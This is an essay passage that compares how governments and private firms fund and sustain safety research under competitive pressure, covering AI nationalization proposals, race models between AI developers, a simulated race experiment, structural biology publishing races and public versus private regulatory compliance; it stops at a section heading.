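# Governments or Private Firms: Who Better Produces and Sustains Safety Research Under Competition

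## The question and the positions people take on it

Safety research is work meant to find out how a technology can cause harm, or how to prevent that harm. An engineer who works out why a reactor's cooling water can boil away is doing safety research. The term doesn't cover following existing safety rules, such as checking the water level every hour because the manual requires it. Governments and private firms have both done safety research on dangerous technologies, often while racing a rival. In a race, staff who study harm are not helping their own side get ahead. People in nuclear power, spaceflight and medicine have long asked whether governments or firms do this research better under that pressure, and which keep it up longer. The question is now also a political one in artificial intelligence (AI), where private companies build the most capable systems and some politicians and writers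 want governments to take over part or all of the work.

Competitive pressure, meaning the disadvantage of being slower than a rival, affects states as well as firms. A weapons laboratory competes with foreign laboratories, and a space agency competes with everyone else seeking money from the same budget.

### Who owns, who regulates, who pays, who does the work

Nationalizing or privatizing a firm changes who owns it, but ownership settles less than it seems to. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) treats ownership and control as half of the picture and government rules as the other half. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area.) His example is the American arms industry. Private shareholders own Lockheed Martin and Boeing, and the US government typically holds no stake.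 But the government is the main buyer, decides which foreigners may see the technology, stations its own employees in the plants, and can compel a firm to put government orders first.

The reverse arrangement also exists. At a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site and a company or university runs it under contract. So stewardship, which covers both ownership and day-to-day control, can be split between a state and a firm, and regulation, funding and research can each be handled by yet another organization.

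| Arrangement | Owner | Regulator | Who pays for safety research | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons laboratory | Federal government | Mostly the department that owns it | Federal government | The contractor's staff |
| Commercial US power reactor | Usually a private utility | A separate federal commission | Government and industry | National laboratories, industry institutes, manufacturers |
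| New medicine | Drug company | A state medicines agency | Mostly the company | Company staff, hospitals, contract research firms |
| Frontier AI model | Private company | Governments where it operates | Mostly the company | Company staff, outside researchers, state AI institutes |

Each of these rows mixes state and private involvement. To assess a claim that the state made nuclear power safe, or that private firms made flying safe, we need to know which of the four roles the state or the firms had.

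### Research, spending and outcomes

Spending is the easiest measure of safety work to count and probably the least informative. A firm can double its safety budget by hiring lawyers and building fences without learning anything new about how its product fails. An analyst on a single salary can find a fatal flaw by reading old incident reports.

Good research can also fail to change the safety outcome, meaning the harm or near-harm that actually occurs. Managers may ignore a finding or classify it. They may also use the added safety margin to improve performance, as when a railway with better brakes runs faster trains and its accident rate stays the same. Outcomes can also improve without any research, because an operator copied somebody else's fix or was lucky for ten years.

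This makes an accident record weak evidence about who does good research. Better evidence is more tedious to collect, because it consists of who found a hazard and when, whom they told, who paid for the work, and whether anyone then changed the design. Dates matter too, because a programme that was excellent for five years and then lost its budget counts in favour of the state or firm that ran it on quality, but against it on persistence.

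### Why firms may do too little

Much of the harm from a large accident falls on people outside the firm. Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on others an externality. Courts can make the firm pay for some of the harm through damages, but limited liability caps the amount because shareholders can lose only what they invested, and a bankrupt company pays its victims little.

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the owners' share is only $10 million, because they cannot lose more than the firm is worth. A research programme costing $30 million a year would halve the chance of the accident. It would save society an expected $50 million a year, which is more than it costs, but it would save the owners only $5 million, so they would expect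 to lose money by funding it.

Rivals can also use a firm's findings for free. If a study costs $30 million and would save each of five competing firms $20 million, together they would save $100 million, but no single firm has reason to pay for it, and each would rather wait for another to do so. A patent does little to protect a finding such as "this valve sticks in the cold". The firm could keep the finding secret to preserve its advantage, but then the other four firms' plants would stay dangerous.

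Competition can also improve safety. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes such "races to the top" in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Competitors have a motive to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish technical safety work so as to look more responsible. They also have a motive to build safer products, to the extent that customers want them and can tell the difference. Customers are less likely to be able to tell when the harm is rare, because they may use a dangerous product for years and see nothing wrong. Formal models and history can both help determine whether competition improves or weakens safety overall.

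### Why states may do too little

A government is responsible, at least in principle, for everyone inside its borders, so harm to a plant's neighbours is its concern. It does not go bankrupt the way a firm does, and it can give its findings away without helping a competitor. On this reasoning, the state should be the natural funder of safety research, but several obstacles arise in practice.

One argument against relying on government is that public bodies have other missions. The usual example is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which for decades ran both the weapons programme and the promotion of civil nuclear power. James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a campaign group, calls it a "cautionary tale" against nationalizing AI infrastructure, arguing that the government put bombs ahead of peaceful electricity. His complaint is about slow commercial progress, but a government that prioritized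 speed could neglect safety research in the same way.

Budget politics is another, because safety research pays off in disasters that do not happen, and a minister cannot show those to voters. Legislatures vote money year by year, and a hazard twenty years away has no constituency now. Harm to people abroad or not yet born is an externality for an elected government, as pollution is for a factory.

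Secrecy is in some respects a bigger problem with governments than with firms, because governments can classify research. Bostrom gives the example of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and they had little information about it. Harry Truman, the vice president, did not know of it until he became president on Franklin Roosevelt's death. This kind of secrecy also prevents outside scientists from correcting errors in the research. Firms keep secrets too, but a court or regulator can often force them to disclose what they know.

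Finally, states enforce rules weakly against themselves. A fine on a public plant moves money from one public account to another, and the inspector and the plant manager may report to the same minister. In the United States, people can sue the federal government only where Congress has consented. Regulators of private firms can come to serve the firms' interests, a familiar danger called regulatory capture. But when one ministry both owns and regulates a plant, something close to capture exists from the start.

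### The positions on AI

Forethought asks whether Western governments should merge all Western AGI development into a single project. Such a project could be a private monopoly, so this is a slightly different question from state versus private ownership, but Forethought expects any such project to be closely tied to the US government.

A merger would remove competition between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still race one another, and regulation could temper the race without a merger. A merger could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooled computing power might lengthen the American lead, leaving more room to slow down at the critical stage. But China might centralize in response, and a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

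A single project offers fewer systems to attack and could call on government protection, but it would also be a more valuable target for thieves. It would leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice, and it would remove the incentive to compete on safety. Its designers could include checks and balances on its power, but because these would be set by policy, they would be easier to undo than the check that an existing rival provides.

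Forethought calls the question "very unclear", but its best guess is that centralizing would be net bad because it would concentrate power. It lists ways this guess could be wrong, including that regulation may fail to restrain the race between private firms. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen. Forethought bases its case mostly on incentives and very little on history.

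A later note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), gives more weight to the state, but only if the first AGI project pulls so far ahead that it in effect becomes a world government. In that case, it favours a government-led project over a private one, because corporate boards were neither designed nor tested for governing political power, and a private system would by default answer to a chief executive or the largest shareholders. The note adds that the government would probably step in anyway, and in haste. It prefers a coalition of democracies, under an explicitly interim arrangement, to any single state. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, also tentatively favours an international project, but worries that it would be more bureaucratic and make worse decisions than well-regulated private development.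 One historical model for such a project is Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite consortium that grew out of an American-led plan of the early 1960s. Its member countries held shares and voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no side on whether to centralize and asks what a US government project would need. Much of her list reads as remedies for the state's usual weaknesses. Technical staff could raise complaints through a dissent channel that must resolve them, and a surrogate would speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as training a new model, and separate teams would estimate and manage risks. Researchers would report dangerous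 capabilities on a fixed schedule, at each set increase in computing power, and whenever a listed capability appeared. For urgent warnings, she borrows from CRITIC, a US intelligence system set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

Bostrom defends a model close to the present arrangement, which he calls "open global investment". One or more corporations develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide can buy shares. The host government sets safety rules and can block a product or halt development, but promises not to seize the company. He argues that a US national project would exclude non-Americans, about 95.8% of the world's population, from ownership, and that foreign powers that hold shares have less reason to race or to sabotage. He also argues that a company and a government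 that each hold real power can check one another, which a secret project run by security agencies would not allow.

The model leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several. A company could pause while its researchers tested safeguards only if it was well ahead of its rivals. Bostrom also concedes that ordinary regulation may be too slow if AI advances very fast, in which case the government might need its own people inside the firm. For historical evidence, he contrasts the secrecy of the Manhattan Project with the long record of property law and of private defence contractors under tight state control. In a preamble to the August 2025 version, he says that he does not hold the proposal with great conviction and wants it available for comparison.

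Other proposals would give the state part ownership of AI companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders calls for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, into a public wealth fund. The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah (2026) writes in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that the fund would come to $7 trillion and that newer companies would owe the tax once their AI sales reached $200 million a year. Sanders cites as precedents Norway's oil fund, now worth more than $2 trillion, and Alaska's, which has paid residents dividends for decades. These are precedents for sharing money, whereas his claim about safety rests on the plan's voting shares and equal representation on each board, which would let the government block decisions that hurt the public.

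OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a much smaller stake, 5%, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. President Trump has spoken of a federal "partnership" with AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that direct state ownership and control could end in a Chinese-style social credit system (Fortune, 2026).

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the founders of both companies set out to protect the public from careless corporate AI, but market incentives turned the companies into what the founders had feared. They propose that, if investors abandon the companies, the government should convert their research arms into something like national laboratories, under congressional oversight,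 and run their data centres like public utilities. Schneier and Sanders cite a "long, successful history" of such American institutions in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power, and note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs.

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants to nationalize the AI companies without waiting for a crash or compensating their owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that a handful of owners control what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. He notes that a senior Anthropic researcher has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and that outsiders cannot see into the companies well enough to judge such warnings. Some readers took the column for a bailout plan. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing,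 unlike the French industrialists who received large payments when their companies were nationalized in the 1980s.

Ackerman sets out the legal route to expropriating AI companies in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter, Forever Wars, in November 2025. It relies on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct civilian industry toward military needs. The industry's leaders compare AI to the atomic bomb and call it vital to national security, and Ackerman argues that if they are right, it is too important for private hands. He acknowledges that the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the steel mills, and that Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse a year later. His fallback is for the government to use its leverage as a customer when the companies need rescue, and to set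 prices just short of confiscation.

Adam Thierer, writing in June 2026 for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes all of this. He rejects both full nationalization and partial stakes, and prefers broad taxes or generally applicable regulation. His main historical case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and prices in the United States. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to reform it in the late 1970s, but Kahn concluded that regulatory capture had gone so deep that only abolishing the board would serve consumers. Thierer finds the same pattern in a century of American communications policy, where licensing and price controls protected monopolies. He also cites reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which describe political interference, unclear responsibility and patronage in state-owned firms. For a recent example,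 he points to the Trump administration, which used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant.

Sanders and Thierer disagree about nearly everything to do with ownership, and neither discusses who would carry out safety research. Hastings-Woodhouse does, and describes a project with separate teams for separate lines of research, so that it does not depend on a single one. But most people in the debate assume that safety research will follow from the right owner. The historical cases can be used to check that assumption.

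### Two obstacles to comparing states with firms

States often take on tasks that no firm would insure, such as the first crewed flights or the handling of bomb material. Comparing raw accident rates can therefore make them look less safe than private firms even when they are safer at each kind of task. Suppose a state agency flies 80 experimental missions, with a 5% chance of loss on each, and 20 routine ones at 1%. It should expect 4.2 losses in 100 missions. A private operator that flies 10 experimental missions at 6% and 90 routine ones at 1.2% should expect about 1.7. The private operator's overall loss rate is less than half the agency's, even though its rate is higher for both kinds of mission.

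This is a selection problem, because whatever decided who got which task also affects the result. It can also arise after the fact. If the US government nationalized AI companies only once investors had given up on them, as Schneier and Sanders propose, public AI labs would start out as failing firms, and a later comparison with the surviving private ones would mean very little. The remedy is to compare similar cases, such as public and private plants that do the same job under the same rules, but such pairs are scarce.

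The other obstacle is that disasters are rare. If each trial has a chance *p* of ending in loss, and the trials are independent, then the chance of *n* trials with no loss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest loss rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence, set that expression equal to 0.05 and solve:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the upper bound on the loss rate after *n* clean flights is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20 clean flights, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula gives 13.9%. A spacecraft that killed its crew on one flight in seven would still have almost a 5% chance of flying 20 times without a loss. The bound falls to about 3% after 100 clean flights and to one in a thousand after around 3,000.

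The true rate may be far lower than the ceiling, and a clean record cannot show whether it is. A state programme with 20 clean flights and a private one with 100 could be equally safe, or either could be much safer than the other. A few losses do not help much, since one loss in 20 flights is consistent with a true rate as high as about 22%. A researcher would need some 2,300 flights from each operator to detect reliably that one loses 2% of its flights and the other 1%. The calculation also assumes a constant loss rate, but engineers change the design of a new vehicle after nearly every flight.

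For this reason researchers often count rule violations, leaks or near misses, which are more common than disasters and frequent enough to give usable statistics. But a plant with many small violations may not be the one that explodes, and state and private plants may differ in how honestly they report.

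## How racing changes spending on safety

Accident records are usually too sparse to show whether a race makes developers neglect safety, so economists and AI researchers have built models of races in which they can state the incentives exactly. A few have also looked for the effect in experiments and in data on how scientists work.

### A race between two developers

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, which neither gets if there is a disaster. Each can either be careful or rush by moving money and staff from safety research to faster development. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 5%. If only one rushes, it wins 70% of the time and the risk rises to 15%. If both rush, each wins half the time, but the risk is 25%.

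A developer's expected payoff is 100 times its chance of winning times the chance of no disaster. If only one developer rushes, it expects 100 × 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5, and its careful rival expects 100 × 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 47.5, B 47.5 | A 25.5, B 59.5 |
| **A rushes** | A 59.5, B 25.5 | A 37.5, B 37.5 |

A does better by rushing whether it expects B to be careful (59.5 against 47.5) or to rush (37.5 against 25.5). The same is true for B, so both rush, and each ends up with 10 less than if both had been careful, even though neither has misjudged the risk. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma and its outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

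A single owner of both projects would add the two payoffs together, getting 95 if both are careful, 85 if one rushes and 75 if both do, so the owner would choose care. Proposals to merge AI projects rely on this reasoning, which applies equally to a government and a private monopoly. But if the owner is racing a foreign state with the same options, the original table applies again, with states in place of developers. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the United States and China in roughly this way to explain why both are speeding up AI investment even though both acknowledge that it could end in catastrophe.

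The dilemma also depends on how much rushing raises the risk. If a lone rusher raised it to 35%, its expected payoff would be 45.5, less than the 47.5 it gets when both developers are careful, so neither would want to rush first. If the risk with both rushing were 60%, a developer that expected its rival to rush would still do so, because its expected payoff would be 20 rather than 19.5. Both developers could then keep rushing or both could stay careful, depending on what each expected of the other. At 65%, rushing against a rusher would bring only 17.5, so care would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

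Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three zones in a model where two firms can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low and pace themselves if it is high. When pacing, the leader pauses until safety research or the rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern is possible. Faster safety research favours pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can advance.

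The firms in this model care only about their own lost profits, so they may keep racing at risks the public would not accept. They also don't pay for safety research, which advances at the same rate whatever they do. The model therefore covers whether firms wait for safety research, but it cannot show who would fund it.

### What makes a race more dangerous

An earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), treats safety as a matter of degree. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The "enmity" between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's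 success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is the extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

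*s* = μ/(*en*)

up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1.5 and full enmity, the probability of disaster is 25% for two teams and 70% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the figure for five teams to 40%. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less.

With two teams, μ = 1.5 and full enmity, knowledge of capabilities raises the risk from 25% to 50% if each team knows only its own, and to 52% if everyone's is public. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

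Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, hidden progress makes pacing harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. The conclusions differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and adjust. AI developers release models repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to their situation. If so, a secret government project could be harder to restrain by mutual agreement than a company whose progress rivals can follow.

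*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer in a catastrophe and would give up its chance of winning. Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk when there are few firms and raises it when there are many.

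In the model, the state can also compete with private firms. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, reports that a government project that put safety before speed could make private rivals more cautious. That result assumes the government project is cautious, and one justified by the race with China might not be.

Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. They split their computing power between customers, capabilities research and safety research. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the prospects of all three, but each lab considers only the harm to itself from the danger it adds. Racing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under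 a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed. The figures for the common rule are the model's output, so they illustrate what follows from the scenario and are not independent evidence that the danger is that high.

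In Gan's model, spending more on safety has a limited effect unless labs also have more time. Racing labs spend 5% of their computing power on safety, and requiring all of them to spend 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. This is partly because Gan assumes that half of the baseline safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns. Still, the result shows why a safety budget is hard to judge without knowing how fast the rest of the firm is moving.

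Gan also separates the effect of the contest for commercial leadership from the effect of the labs' neglect of the danger to others. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The contest's share depends on which is removed first, and it averages 65% over the two orders. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average is 44%.

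If one lab slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Publishing all capability research immediately would slow the race, since no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

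Before most of these models appeared, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would help companies escape the dilemma. The three, who then worked at OpenAI, name five factors. One is trust that the other side will be careful. The remaining four correspond to payoffs in the two-developer table:

- a larger shared gain when both are careful (the 47.5)
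- a smaller loss for a careful developer whose rival rushes (the 25.5)
- a smaller gain for a lone rusher (the 59.5)
- a larger shared loss when both rush (the 37.5)

They suggest joint research on safety problems, more outside oversight and rewards for meeting safety standards. They also state that they assume at least a moderate advantage to being first. In many industries, latecomers do better than pioneers because they can copy the pioneers' research and learn from their mistakes. Where that is true, a company loses less by waiting for safety work to finish.

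### Warnings that speed up a rival

Safety research can reveal a developer's progress to its competitors. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders repair their systems, but it also revealed to competitors what Anthropic could build. Ding (2026) uses the episode to introduce a model of such disclosures in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, but notes that public records cannot show whether OpenAI changed its release schedule in response.

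In the model, a lab finds solid evidence of a hazard and decides whether to publish it. A rival cannot see how advanced the lab is, but knows that dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. The rival may therefore speed up after a warning, even though it believes the warning. Advanced labs lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

A government might try to fix this by paying for warnings. As long as the rival speeds up after some warnings but not all, doubling a lab's total reward for reporting doubles the number of warnings. It also doubles the chance that each warning leads the rival to speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often, which an official who counted only warnings would miss.

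Voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk of an accident if the lab's only reward is a lower chance of that accident, because the lab would issue a warning only if the repairs were worth more to it than the harm from rivals speeding up. Outside payments remove this safeguard. Ding finds that these payments reduce risk only when the lab has little at stake in an accident, and then only up to a limit. Adding a confidential reporting channel can make rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning.

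### When competition raises safety spending

Competition can have the opposite effect when customers are the people at risk and can tell which product is safer. In the two-developer example, suppose customers avoid a rushed product, so that a developer who rushes alone wins only 40% of the time. Against a careful rival, a developer would then expect 34 from rushing and 47.5 from taking care. Against a rival that rushes, it would expect 37.5 from rushing and 51 from taking care. Both developers would therefore choose care without a regulator or an agreement.

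*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the economic theory behind this reversal. When products are close substitutes, firms can win customers by offering more safety, and may even spend more on it than is socially worthwhile. When products are very different, each firm behaves more like a monopolist and spends too little. Competition does much less to prevent accidents that hurt only outsiders, because customers have little reason to switch suppliers over them.

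Even for products, competition can discourage safety research because, unlike the cost of ordinary precautions, its cost is mostly fixed and comes before any sales. If more competitors enter the market, each firm has fewer sales to cover the cost of the same study. Copying by rivals also gives firms less reason to compete for customers on safety. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, points to insurers as a possible funder besides the state and the competing firms. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates vehicles for crash safety and develops safer technology, because they pay when cars crash.

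Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds both effects in one supply chain. A provider trains a language model, and competing firms pay to use it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee and decides whether to pay for further training. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little because the agencies keep part of the benefit.

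Tsoy's model covers only small errors, not catastrophes. The agencies lose reputation or are fined for their own accidents. In the race models, a disaster harms everyone, while only the winner gains from speed. Even if firms compete hard to make a chatbot polite, we can therefore infer little about how much they will spend on preventing a rare disaster.

### An experiment with a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and put them in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental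 money.

A winner could still lose everything earned in the task. The risk of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Players chose unsafe development about as often under the 90% maximum as under the 60% one, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, although the researchers had predicted that the 90% group would be safer. Their prediction that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices also did not hold. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe development more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

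The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest pattern is imitation. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when players' first-round choices were left out (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, each step behind was instead estimated to lower the odds.

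Every pair in the experiment was racing, so with no comparison group without a rival, the experiment can't show that racing causes unsafe choices. It also can't show how people behave when others would share the harm, because the risk fell only on the player who took it. Still, it suggests that one developer's carelessness can spread to another, as the two-developer example would predict if players mostly respond to what they see.

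### Racing to publish in structural biology

Structural biology has no disasters, but it provides better evidence about actual research. Researchers have also studied whether thin profits make airlines less safe and whether deadlines make drug reviewers less careful, but quality is easier to measure in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used 20,434 newly solved structures from the archive to study what happens when scientists compete to be first.

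Hill and Stein counted a project as a race if the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winning team's became public. This definition includes only races that were close at the end, so they also estimated how attractive each project had looked beforehand. They did this by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, based on the type of protein, the organism it came from, earlier papers about it and thousands of other details. To measure quality, they combined the resolution of the X-ray data, how well the model fitted data held back for checking, and how many of the model's bond angles were implausible.

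Hill and Stein then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising projects were about 4 percentage points more likely to end up in a race, from a base of around 6%. Scientists finished these projects more than two months sooner, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations among projects run by the same lead scientist, so careless laboratories choosing popular proteins do not fully explain it.

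Evidence from structural genomics groups supports the view that competition caused part of the drop in quality on promising proteins. Those proteins might also be harder to solve, and although controlling for the size of the molecule barely changed the result, size is only one kind of difficulty. The US government funded the structural genomics groups to solve a wide variety of proteins and so make later ones easier. These groups had less reason to care about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If difficulty alone explained the drop in quality, their work on promising proteins should have suffered just as much as other scientists' work, but it suffered less.

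Hill and Stein found a similar effect in a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to researchers in several fields. Those who thought it very competitive planned to work faster and make fewer quality checks. The penalty for coming second may be smaller than scientists fear. In an earlier study of the same archive, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although winners got more attention.

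Later teams usually repaired the poor structures, but most repairs required a new experiment, at roughly $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. Biologists could make these repairs after publication, but a developer who rushes a study of a reactor or a spacecraft may learn of the mistake from an accident.

Public money funded both the structural genomics groups and many of the university laboratories that rushed, so the groups' better record is not evidence that the state does better research than private firms. The groups differed from those laboratories mainly in their mission, which rewarded them for covering many proteins rather than for publishing first.

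## Public and private facilities under the same safety rules

American power plants, hospitals and water utilities allow a fairly close comparison of public and private operators. The largest such study found that public operators break pollution rules somewhat more often. China's coal mines allow a rougher comparison, but there large state mines long had far fewer deaths per tonne than small private and village mines.

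Both comparisons measure compliance or deaths, not research. They concern how owners act on safety findings once a regulator, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), has turned those findings into rules.

### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Political scientists had mostly relied on case studies of single agencies until Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2015), compared thousands of facilities under the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. Their Clean Air Act records covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. Their Safe Drinking Water Act records covered 4,277 utilities serving at least 10,000 people each from 2010 to 2013, and about 89% of these utilities were public.

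For power plants and hospitals, Konisky and Teodoro controlled for whether the facility was a major polluter and for its violations, inspections and penalties the year before. For water utilities, they controlled for past violations and penalties, the number of people served, whether the utility used groundwater, whether it bought its water from a wholesaler, and roughly how old the system was. Both analyses also controlled for the state, the year, and the county's income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up.

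| Facilities | Type of violation | Average, all owners | Public compared with private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals | Any noncompliance in the year | Just over 11% of facilities | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals | High-priority violation, usually of a pollution limit | Just over 5% of facilities | 20% more likely |
| Water utilities | Health violation (too much of a contaminant, or missing treatment) | 0.15 a year | 14% more |
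| Water utilities | Monitoring violation (missing or late tests and reports) | 0.69 a year | 29% more |

A public power plant or hospital was about one percentage point more likely than a private one to be in violation in a given year, a small gap in absolute terms. For water utilities, the table's percentages understate the relative difference because they are calculated by dividing the gap predicted for one typical state by the average for the whole sample. The model's coefficients imply that a public water utility commits about 1.6 times as many health violations and 1.7 times as many monitoring violations as an otherwise identical private one.

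The evidence on penalties is weaker. Among power plants and hospitals that broke the air rules, public ones were about 20% less likely to be fined, but almost as likely to receive any sanction at all. Public water utilities that broke the rules were about 3 percentage points less likely to face formal enforcement, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Konisky and Teodoro still count it as support because their data cover nearly every recorded violation rather than a sample. But chance also affects which violators inspectors pursue in any four-year period, so the gap could be due to chance even with complete records.

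When they widened the air analysis to every type of facility that reports to the federal government, public facilities still violated more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attributed this to the variety of plants in the larger group, which makes it harder to compare like with like.

An earlier survey, Davies and Probst (2001), in *Regulating Government*, found that public bodies made up two-thirds of the major facilities in significant violation of the Clean Water Act. Cities own most American sewage works, so we would expect a large public share, but public facilities were also more likely than private ones to be in violation. Davies and Probst considered the Department of Energy's nuclear sites the country's worst hazardous waste problem. The public record on air pollution looked more ordinary. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power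 company, generated 4.3% of the country's electricity and emitted 4.3% of its sulphur dioxide. Davies and Probst called the available data "woefully inadequate" and intended their study as a first look.

### Why public managers might break more rules

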